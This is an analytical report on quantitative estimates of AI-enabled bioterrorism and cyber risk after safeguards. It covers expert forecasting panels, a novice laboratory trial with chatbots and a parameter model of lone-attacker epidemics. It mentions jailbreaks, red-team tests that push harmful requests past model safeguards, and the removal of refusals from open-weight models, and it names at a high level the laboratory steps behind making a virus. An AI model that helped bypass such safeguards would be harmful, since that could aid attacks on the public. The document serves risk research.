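# Published numerical estimates of AI-enabled biological and cyber risk after mitigations

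## What an estimate of risk after safeguards measures

Companies that build general-purpose AI models test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If it could, they add safeguards to make misuse harder. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for harmful content), banning accounts and restricting access. Others can also reduce the risk. DNA suppliers, for example, can check their customers and the sequences they order. "Mitigation" covers both kinds of measure. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and a few research groups have tried to estimate it numerically.

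Few published studies estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, which is the number a regulator or an ordinary citizen would want. The headline figures in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research non-profit GovAI, assume no further mitigations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to cyberattacks as models score higher on benchmarks. One of the few before-and-after comparisons comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarizes a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI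 lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse) and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Other studies use different outcomes and periods, so their numbers cannot be compared directly with these.

### Scenario, probability, consequence

The usual definition of risk goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a list, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. For cyber risk, one scenario might be ransomware at a small firm and another an attack on a power grid.

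Expected harm is the probability of each scenario multiplied by its damage, summed over all scenarios, and is usually given in deaths or dollars a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses it as the basic quantity for setting limits on misuse. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to call probability times damage "the risk". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both equal one expected death, but few people would treat them alike. Paté-Cornell (2025) raises the same objection in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* for decision-makers who care more about the extremes than the average, and most of the worry about AI and biology concerns the extremes.

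Kaplan and Garrick (1981) also wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards make the risk smaller but never zero. In response to the objection that any list of scenarios will leave some out, they proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list such unknown unknowns among the main reasons why risks from advanced AI are so hard to estimate.

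### The same sum, three times

Baseline risk is the risk in a study's comparison case, which varies between studies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method from the research group SaferAI, assumes attackers who make little or no use of AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that one particular assistant is not released. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% is its panel's unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes the AI progress the experts expected by then.

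With a baseline fixed, the analyst does one calculation three times. Every number in the following table is invented.

| Invented example | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 2% | 11% | 4% |

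The baseline is 200 expected deaths a year. AI adds 1,000 deaths without safeguards and 200 with them, so the residual risk is 400. The safeguards remove 80% of the risk that AI adds and cut the total by two thirds, from 1,200 to 400, but the total is still twice what it would be without AI.

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with other tools. In the table, AI access multiplies the chance of success per attempt by 4 without safeguards and by 1.6 with them. Added risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage they do. Clymer and colleagues instead use "uplift" to mean the difference in expected harm, which is the 200 extra deaths in the last column.

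### Where the inputs come from

The simplest approach is to ask a panel of experts to estimate the total risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. They can allow for routes to disaster that nobody has written down. But an outsider cannot easily tell which assumption most affects the estimate, or what would change it.

Other analysts break the attack into steps, estimate each one and multiply the results. Righetti starts with the number of people with the relevant training, then estimates the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, and the deaths in the resulting epidemic. Murray and colleagues use the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of getting through each stage, and damage per success. A reader can dispute any single input and recalculate the result. But Murray and colleagues concede that using finer steps introduces its own errors. The model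 omits paths that an expert would have allowed for implicitly, and two experts may picture different mechanisms for the same step, so that the combined estimate doesn't describe a coherent attack.

A third approach starts from tests of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer pays a red team (people hired to attack the system) to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long that takes. The developer adds this delay to the time a novice would need for the attack, then estimates how many novices would give up before finishing. An advantage of this approach is that the risk figure directly uses a measurement of the safeguards. Experts must still estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long would-be attackers would persist, and Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

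### Why history does not settle it

All of these approaches rely on judgement because the record of past attacks is so sparse. Suppose fifty years pass without one attack of a certain kind. If the yearly probability was constant, the record rules out values above roughly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, but true rates of 5% and 0.01% are both consistent with it. Murray and colleagues make this point about biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks gives an upper bound. The record also comes from a world without the capability in question, and Paté-Cornell notes that past events may not represent future ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies its method to biology and finds too little evidence to support a quantitative floor.

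Cyber incidents are far more common, so their baseline rate is easier to estimate. AI's contribution is harder to estimate because models and attack statistics are changing at the same time, and Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily trace a shift in the statistics to a given level of AI capability.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrated with a lottery basket. Giving an event a probability of 0.3% means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing one of three marked coupons from a basket of a thousand. They argued that probability is needed precisely when data are scarce, contrary to the objection that it is useless without data. If probability is a degree of belief, the published figures are statements of what somebody believes, and a different group of well-informed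 people may believe something else.

### Collecting judgements and combining them

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting such beliefs as numbers. To curb overconfidence, Murray and colleagues ask each expert first for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value.

They also ran a small test of the quality of the review behind their baseline figures. They altered three of twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. But the test used only one expert, who knew that some values might be false.

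In a Delphi study, experts give estimates in rounds. They first answer alone, then see the group's answers, often discuss them, and may revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a version that doesn't require agreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. Some of the narrowing presumably came from what respondents learned from the trial, but a group can also converge on a wrong number.

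Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. A computer draws a random value for each input from the range the experts gave, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, illustrates the method with a hypothetical example that has five steps and a fixed toll of 100,000 deaths. He took the step probabilities from accuracy scores in an OpenAI experiment, in which 50 participants planned with a chatbot and the internet and 50 with the internet alone. After 10,000 runs, the expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

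These figures don't estimate real risk, because good marks on a written plan are a weak proxy for success in a laboratory and the calculation leaves out the number of attempts per year. The example does show how multiplication magnifies small differences. An average gain of about 28% per step is enough to produce the 3.4-fold gap, even though, by Walsh's account, the experiment found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

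A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. Say, with invented numbers again, that an attacker can get in by phishing (30%) or through unpatched software (20%) and must then run malicious code (50%). The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, and the chance of success is 22%. Analysts can add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that raises several of these probabilities together. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues leave out some links, including the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Leaving out a positive link like this lowers the estimate of expected harm.

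### Medians, means and intervals

Estimates of rare disasters are nearly always skewed, with most of the plausible values small and a few enormous. The median is the value with half the probability above it and half below. The mean is the average of all the values weighted by their probability, so a few enormous values can dominate it. A 90% credible interval is a range in which the estimator places 90% of their probability, usually with 5% below it and 5% above.

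A hypothetical case shows how much the median, the mean and the product of medians can differ. An estimator assigns a 60% probability to a success chance of 0.1% per attempt and 40% to a chance of 1%. Independently, the estimator assigns 60% to a toll of 1,000 deaths per success and 40% to a toll of 100,000. Expected deaths per attempt are then 1 (with probability 36%), 10 (24%), 100 (24%) or 1,000 (16%). The median is 10, the mean is about 187, and the 90% interval runs from 1 to 1,000. Multiplying the two medians, 0.1% and 1,000 deaths, gives 1, which is a tenth of the true median and less than a hundredth of the mean. Multiplying the means of independent quantities gives the correct mean, but multiplying medians gives the correct median only for certain distributions, such as the lognormal, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

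Righetti gives a baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone-attacker epidemics, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. His chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the 2,000 is evidently a median. If the distribution were lognormal, the mean would be about four times higher, near 8,000, and the mean is the relevant figure for comparing costs and benefits. Multiplying the central values in his table, a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths, also gives 3,750 rather than 2,000. Mixing medians with means can produce a gap of that size. For example, a lognormal distribution with his 90% interval for deaths in an epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

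Intervals also differ in what they cover. Righetti's describes his own uncertainty about the risk. Murray and colleagues ask experts how unsure they are about the average of each input, which leaves out how much individual attacks vary around that average. They acknowledge that this probably understates the total where a few attacks cause most of the damage. The bars on the Forecasting Research Institute's chart are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's median, so they mainly reflect how many experts answered and how much those experts disagreed. With enough respondents, a bar can be short even if every respondent is very unsure.

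## The Forecasting Research Institute's panels on epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reprinted. The institute published the results in July 2025. It later surveyed 77 forecasters about a laboratory trial in which novices attempted some of the work of making a virus. Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check, but the trial made it possible to check at least some of the beliefs behind them.

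### The 2025 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. It recruited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute reports that 27 of the 46 experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and that 78% had a doctorate. The experts are well qualified, but they aren't a random sample of biologists. Those who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than colleagues who don't.

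Every panelist estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then made conditional forecasts, which are probabilities estimated on the assumption that a stated condition holds. Thirteen of the conditions described capabilities that AI might show in a test in the first quarter of 2026. The table gives the experts' main median forecasts.

| Assumption | Median probability for 2028 | Before or after mitigation |
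|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Neither: includes whatever AI progress and safeguards each expert expected |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | Before |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | Before |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% | After |

The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers to the capability questions. They had disagreed more in the institute's 2022 tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts' median estimate there for the risk of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was almost four times the superforecasters'.

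The experts' median was 1.25% if half of all non-experts can make influenza virus and 1.5% if a chatbot has done well on a written test, even though the first situation is presumably more dangerous. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign that AI would also help skilled people, or would help with worse viruses. It's also possible that medians from 46 people are too imprecise to distinguish figures a quarter of a percentage point apart, in which case both are best read as "somewhat above 1%".

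### What the safeguards and screening would remove

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute newsletter post about the study, reports how experts expected two sets of measures to change their forecasts. The institute asked them to suppose that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The first set of measures was safeguards against jailbreaks and a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, with closed weights. The second was mandatory screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies. With both sets in place, the median forecast returned close to the baseline in either case.

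In the 50% case, AI raises the median forecast by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the measures lower it by 0.85 points, to 0.4%. The measures therefore remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds and 68% of the total risk. The remaining risk is a third higher than the 0.3% baseline.

The 89% is only a rough indication because it compares the medians of three separate columns of answers, and the median expert in one column may not be the median expert in the next. Here are three invented experts whose answers have the same medians as the published ones.

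| Invented expert | Baseline | With AI capability | With capability and measures | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 71% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| C | 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 67% |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 67% |

No expert in this example thinks the measures remove more than 71% of the added risk, but a calculation from the medians gives 89%. In other cases, the same method could give a figure that is too low. To find out what the panel thinks about the measures, an analyst would have to calculate the share of added risk that each expert thinks they remove, and then take the median.

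The 89% reduction can't be credited to AI companies' safeguards alone, because it also includes the effect of DNA screening. The two act at different points, since an attacker who gets instructions out of a model still needs DNA, and many combinations of effectiveness would give the same total. If each independently stopped two thirds of the added risk, one ninth would remain, which is a reduction of 89%. If either one stopped half and the other stopped 78%, the result would be nearly the same.

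The AI part of the mitigations itself combines two measures, protecting models against jailbreaks and keeping their weights closed. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can download them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or retrain it to stop refusing. Protection against jailbreaks therefore does little unless the weights stay closed, and no single company can ensure that all the others keep theirs closed. The 0.4% estimate doesn't apply if some developers publish the weights of equally capable models.

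The experts also had to judge for themselves how well the measures would work, and none of the 0.85 points comes from measuring how long real safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

### A test result that came years early

The panel's highest figure depended on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Safety researchers have long regarded this kind of troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for a terrorist group trying to make a biological weapon. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the panel study, said in the TIME article that with AI the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people."

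*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of such tests. Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and help from colleagues. The full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. On the other 107, experts scored only 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and it measures knowledge that would be useful for misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack.

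The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. Because the experts had attached so much risk to this threshold, the institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, to find out whether AI had reached it. OpenAI's model o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also achieved another capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

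Taken literally, the panel's forecast for 2028 should have risen to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can put the chance of that match at no more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. After the match has happened, the 0.3% forecast is no longer consistent with that forecaster's own beliefs.

The 77 forecasters in the later survey answered after August 2025, when the o3 result was public, but their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, far below 1.5%. Their question was also slightly broader, because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The two groups were different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. The 2025 panel may have pictured a world in which AI was advancing quickly on every front, and the test result alone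 may have looked less alarming by late 2025. But a conditional forecast also depends on people predicting how they will react to news, and they can get this wrong.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran its trial to find out whether AI that scores well on biology tests helps beginners do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included o3, ran without safety classifiers, so the results concern AI help before safeguards.

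For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organizers set the goals, and participants had to work out the methods and choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks covered much of the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids, and producing adeno-associated virus, which can't replicate by itself. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

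| Task | Internet and LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI finished all the core tasks, compared with five without it, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues estimate the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with AI lowering a novice's chances of success and with AI more than doubling them. They had planned for much higher success rates, and at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

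After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis chosen after the fact is less trustworthy than one registered in advance, but here the two don't conflict. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, and a very large one is hard to reconcile with either analysis.

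Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with tasks done on a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) on a range of written and programming tasks in biology. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, but the tasks didn't involve keeping cells alive. Participants in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle a flask teaches things that a written answer doesn't. On the cloning task, the models often gave these participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

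The way people used the models also limited how much the models helped. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image to the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), argues that such trials may underestimate what AI makes possible in the real world, since people will learn to use the models better and others will build tools on top of them. However, heavy users in the trial did no better at cell culture than light users, so practice alone may not be enough.

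The trial's conditions differed from those an attacker would face, so its success rate of about 5% doesn't measure what share of novices could make a weapon. Active Site made the task easier by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, simplifying the cloning, and choosing a virus that is generally easier to build than influenza. It was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and had 156 hours in all. The trial tested only beginners and didn't measure how much AI would help a trained virologist or a team.

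### What the forecasters had predicted

Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, and the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The ratios in this table come from dividing the medians.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
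| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters. All three groups expected more success than there was, but the trial is stronger evidence against some predictions than others. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the prediction of 12% may have been right. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with roughly 2% to 13%. The prediction of 27% is far outside that range, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

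It is less certain that they were wrong about AI's relative effect. A ratio of 2.3 is inside the 95% confidence interval for the main result and just inside the credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the three core tasks from Hong and colleagues' statistical model.

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, despite the virologists' knowledge of laboratory work. That's true of the success rates, but the virologists' figure for the ratio, 1.3, was the closest in the table to the model's best estimate for the core tasks, 1.32. The virologists seem to have overestimated beginners in general, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is at first, but to have been more realistic about what a chatbot adds. The groups were small, and none of the institute's tests found a statistically significant difference between them. When the institute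 repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the three groups held in just over three quarters of the samples, which is decent but not conclusive evidence for that order.

### The outbreak forecast after the trial

The same 77 people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" included accidents such as laboratory leaks, so part of the baseline has nothing to do with misuse, and AI safeguards such as classifiers and account bans would not reduce that part.

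The panelists' median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Those two values differ by a factor of 200, much more than the conditional medians in this field differ from each other. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, for example, is a factor of five.

Three months later the institute told the forecasters how the trial had turned out and asked them again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents had also seen one another's answers, so the trial may not account for all of the change.

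The institute looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These estimates are not necessarily more reliable than the full panel's. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists, so their lower figure may reflect the group's makeup. The institute also concedes that its cut-off of the top 20% was arbitrary. And an accurate forecast of what undergraduates can do in eight weeks is only weak evidence that someone can judge how many people want to start an epidemic.

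All the forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models. If only 5% of the group with LLMs completed the core tasks, the median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if 25% of them succeeded while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. (The 0.3% is a little above the 0.2% from the resurvey, although the condition describes more or less what had already happened. Medians this close together aren't worth telling apart.)

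A fivefold increase in novices' success corresponds to roughly a doubling of risk. This makes sense if most of the risk comes from accidents or from states and trained scientists, whose abilities the trial doesn't measure, or if making a virus is only one of several obstacles an attacker faces. An increase in the number of capable novices would then affect only part of the total risk.

The 1.3% is also close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave when it assumed that half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The two groups answered somewhat different questions about a world in which beginners can do this work, so their agreement is mildly reassuring about the method, though the projects are linked. Righetti, whose model for GovAI covers only lone attackers, co-authored both the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper and Active Site's trial. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026),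 the report of a workshop on methods for estimating AI risk, also describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unsolved challenge.

### Too slow on tests, too high on laboratory work

Forecasters were badly wrong about how soon AI would pass a test and about how much it would help people in a laboratory. A risk estimate for 2028 that relies on experts' timelines is too low if capabilities arrive years earlier than they expect, but too high if those capabilities help beginners less than they expect. There is no reason to think that the two errors cancel out exactly.

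The virology test and the Active Site trial aren't independent either, because both involved o3. By April 2025, o3 had matched the best team of virologists, which met the condition for the experts' 1.5% forecast, a fivefold increase in risk. That summer, Active Site gave novices access to o3 and competing models without safety classifiers, and about one in twenty completed the core tasks. Meeting the forecast's condition evidently did not immediately produce many competent amateurs. The case for a figure as high as 1.5% now has to rely more on AI helping people who already have some training, or on better models and more skilled users.

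The condition behind the before-and-after comparison, that AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, looks further away. It is far from 5% of non-experts finishing three separate tasks with an easier virus in a well-stocked laboratory. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is therefore a forecast of how much safeguards and screening would help under a condition that had not been met by mid-2025. The 0.4% is not an estimate of the residual risk from that year's models, and the same package would not necessarily remove 89% of whatever smaller risk those models added.

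After seeing the results, the median respondent expected 7% of the LLM group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2030 ran from 8% to 15%, so most forecasters expected the success rate to remain below the 25% case, with its 0.7% risk of an outbreak. The respondents may have learned from their mistake about the laboratory. They may also have overcorrected after one small trial of models that were already ageing when it ended; according to METR, companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The 2025 panel was also well qualified, but its median forecast that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030 was wrong. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, and a repeat with 2026 models could test the 7% forecast.

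## GovAI's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

Righetti's report turns the result of a trial like Active Site's into an annual risk by multiplying six parameters.

GovAI's model covers only epidemics caused by lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who aren't directed by a state or a terrorist organization. An epidemic is defined as a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model focuses on contagious diseases because few other weapons could kill on that scale, and on lone attackers because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

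His results assume no new mitigations, but the baseline includes current obstacles such as policing and voluntary checks by many DNA suppliers. For the AI scenarios, he imagines a trial in which participants use models that don't refuse risky questions.

### The six parameters

The model starts with the number of people who have some relevant education and enough money for the equipment. Righetti sorts them into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He extrapolates from American data. For the last group, he multiplies 4 million people per year of age by 40 years, by the 30% share with enough money, and by 4 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 190 million. He rounds this to 200 million and estimates the other groups at 20 million STEM graduates and 150,000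 biologists.

Taking influenza as the benchmark, he then estimates that 20% of the biologists, 1% of the STEM graduates and 0.05% of the rest could make a virus in a working laboratory. Experts disagree widely. Twelve experts in an earlier assessment gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance, while the answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about 11%.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The panel's median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. By these estimates, 85% of successes would come from people who work at it for at least six months. AI would raise the overall success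 rate much only if it helped people a great deal in the first three to six months, before most of them give up.

The operational parameter is the share of people with the laboratory skills who would also manage everything else, including getting materials and avoiding arrest. Records of past plots suggest a rate of around 20% for lone attackers. Righetti uses 26% for novices because anyone who has got through the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined. He uses 65% for the biologists, partly because they have more plausible reasons for ordering materials.

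The fourth parameter is the share who would put at least a month of effort into an attempt in a given year. He uses 0.3 per million for biologists, 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20%, since a released virus might infect only a few people. He got this figure by multiplying three guesses and rounding the result: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures such as quarantine. He withholds some of his reasoning because it is sensitive.

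He bases his estimate of deaths from an epidemic that has taken off on the record of natural epidemics, and uses 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on rare, very large epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the averages drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

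### Working through the baseline

Of the 150,000 biologists, 20% (30,000) could make a virus, and 65% of those (19,500) could also complete the remaining steps. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the expected number of successful releases is 0.00585 a year, or about one every 170 years. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from this group is about 0.12%. The same calculation for all three groups is shown below.

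| Baseline, before new mitigations | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | |
| Would succeed at the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% | |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Successful releases a year | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 | 0.00767 |
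| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.005% | 0.153% |

Righetti's own Monte Carlo simulation, with 100,000 runs, gives totals of 89,000 capable people and a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The agreement is good. About three quarters of the baseline risk comes from the smallest group, the biologists, who are far more capable than STEM graduates and, he assumes, ten times as likely to try.

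The table in his executive summary does not reproduce this result. It labels the operational parameter as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", and gives 67% for biologists and 33% for the other groups. Read literally, that would leave about 278,000 capable people, three times his total. The label is evidently a mistake, because the body of the report defines the parameter as a success rate and goes from 33,000 biologists who can make a virus to 22,000 who can also do the rest. The table also rounds the novices' 26% up to 33%, and the share of everyone else who could make a virus from 0.05% up to 0.1%. With the label corrected, these rounded figures give about 152,000 capable people, although the chance of an epidemic rises only to 0.17%.

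The body is also inconsistent about novices' operational success. Righetti says in the text that he raised it to 50%, but the tables of parameters and results list 26%. At 50%, the baseline would barely move, to 0.19%, but the figure for his main AI scenario would nearly double, to about 2%, because most of the risk in that scenario comes from novices.

Multiplying the probability of an epidemic by the table's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic doesn't give the printed 2,000 deaths a year, probably because the 2.5 million is a mean and the 2,000 is a median. Righetti's results support this explanation. Dividing deaths a year by probability gives 1.33 million deaths per epidemic in both the baseline and the main AI scenario. So the simulation's median for deaths per epidemic is evidently about half the table's figure, and the gap has nothing to do with AI.

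### What AI changes

Righetti defines his main scenario by the results of two tests. In one, a randomized trial finds that 11% of STEM graduates with AI can make an influenza virus within three months, compared with 1% without it. In the other, AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. He calls the two capabilities "AI Lab Coach" and "AI Ops Coach".

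If AI passes both tests, he estimates that the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% (90% interval 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000).

The laboratory trial measures only one of the changes behind this sevenfold increase. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles biologists' success rate to 40%, raises the rate for people without a STEM degree to 1%, and makes everyone except the biologists twice as likely to try, because people are more willing to attempt something that might work. The next table adds these changes one at a time, using the central values.

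| Change, added in order | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| STEM graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

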